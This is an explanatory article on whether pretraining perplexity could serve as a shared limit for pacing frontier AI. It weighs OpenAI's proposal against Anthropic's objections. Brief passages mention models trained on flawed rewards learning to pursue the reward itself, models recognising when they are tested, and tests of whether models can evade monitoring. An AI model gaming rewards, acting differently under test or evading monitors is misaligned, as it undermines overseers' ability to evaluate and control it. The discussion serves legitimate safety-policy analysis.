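A model might give the three words in "the cat sat", each treated as one token, probabilities of 1/5, 1/10 and 1/20. Their product is 1/1,000, whose natural logarithm is −6.91. Dropping the minus sign and dividing by the three tokens gives a log-perplexity of 2.30, so the perplexity is e^2.30, or 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. A better model that gave the words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4. Because lower scores are better, a limit on perplexity bars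 models from scoring below it.

Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss. Pretraining loss is a model's loss after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's figures. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively in steps. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

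Pachocki argues from this history that new abilities appear as the loss falls, and that the measure will stay useful after models outgrow today's benchmarks. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score they won't pass until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. He didn't set the first limit or a date for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

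For developers, this measure has an advantage over capability tests because they can forecast the loss and watch it fall during pretraining, so they could stop before crossing a limit. Perplexity also reflects efficiency gains, which a count of operations doesn't. This now matters because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in early December. Those models fall below the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act.

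Comparing scores between companies is much harder. Suppose a second model splits "the cat sat" into six tokens and gives the whole phrase the same probability as the first, 1 in 1,000. Its log-perplexity is 6.91 ÷ 6 = 1.15 and its perplexity is about 3.2, though it predicts the phrase no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, but the companies would still have to use the same test passage. OpenAI measured its published scores on its internal code, which no other company can use.

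Pachocki also acknowledges that some text is unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, going from 1.00 to 0.95 would remove an eighth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of it. Lowering the limit by equal amounts could therefore permit very different gains in capability. No score on this scale corresponds to human intelligence, so it is an odd basis for limits defined relative to people.

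### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He compared loss with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

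| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit could also fail to restrict Model C. If its developer did all the additional training by reinforcement learning, C would have the same pretraining loss as A, however much better it had become at hacking.

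Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the score once it became a limit, for instance by changing what they train on. His third is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous because a model trained on badly designed rewards may learn to pursue the reward itself. He notes that in Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak support, as he partly concedes, because models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

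OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply in the first days after Kaplan's article. But Pachocki had already admitted in the original post that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity, and had proposed also using "other measurements". The two scientists therefore disagree more about how much weight to give perplexity than about what it misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi considers it useful but incomplete, and notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A regulator relying on that curve alone would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

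Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. This combination covers more of the risk, but it gives developers no single threshold to plan around, and somebody would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

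A waiting period does not require an intelligence score, but it does require a definition of the research that must wait. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using such a model in research meant to make later models more capable, and exempts safety research. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest that a workable definition must hold up when companies relabel their work to avoid it, and that reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it applies. They would rather restrict some harmless work by mistake than exempt work that speeds up AI. By these standards, perplexity is a weak measure because companies can switch to reinforcement learning, and the Sanders bill's definition is weak because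 reasonable experts would disagree on how it applies.

Both companies have a commercial interest in which measure is adopted. A loss limit would constrain pretraining, where OpenAI's progress accelerated sharply in 2026, but not reinforcement learning. OpenAI's choice of measure therefore doesn't seem purely self-interested, but without a proposed number nobody can tell whether the limit would restrict OpenAI soon or only in several years. Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, favours a broader set of measures that includes an index it calculates itself. Counting reinforcement learning would restrict Anthropic as well, so Kaplan's main objection isn't obviously self-serving either.

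Outsiders can't currently check either company's figures, because one set depends on private code and the other on a private index. For a shared limit to work, an independent body would have to keep a test passage secret, run it on each company's raw model before reinforcement learning, and then test the finished model separately. The companies would have to give that body access to unreleased models.
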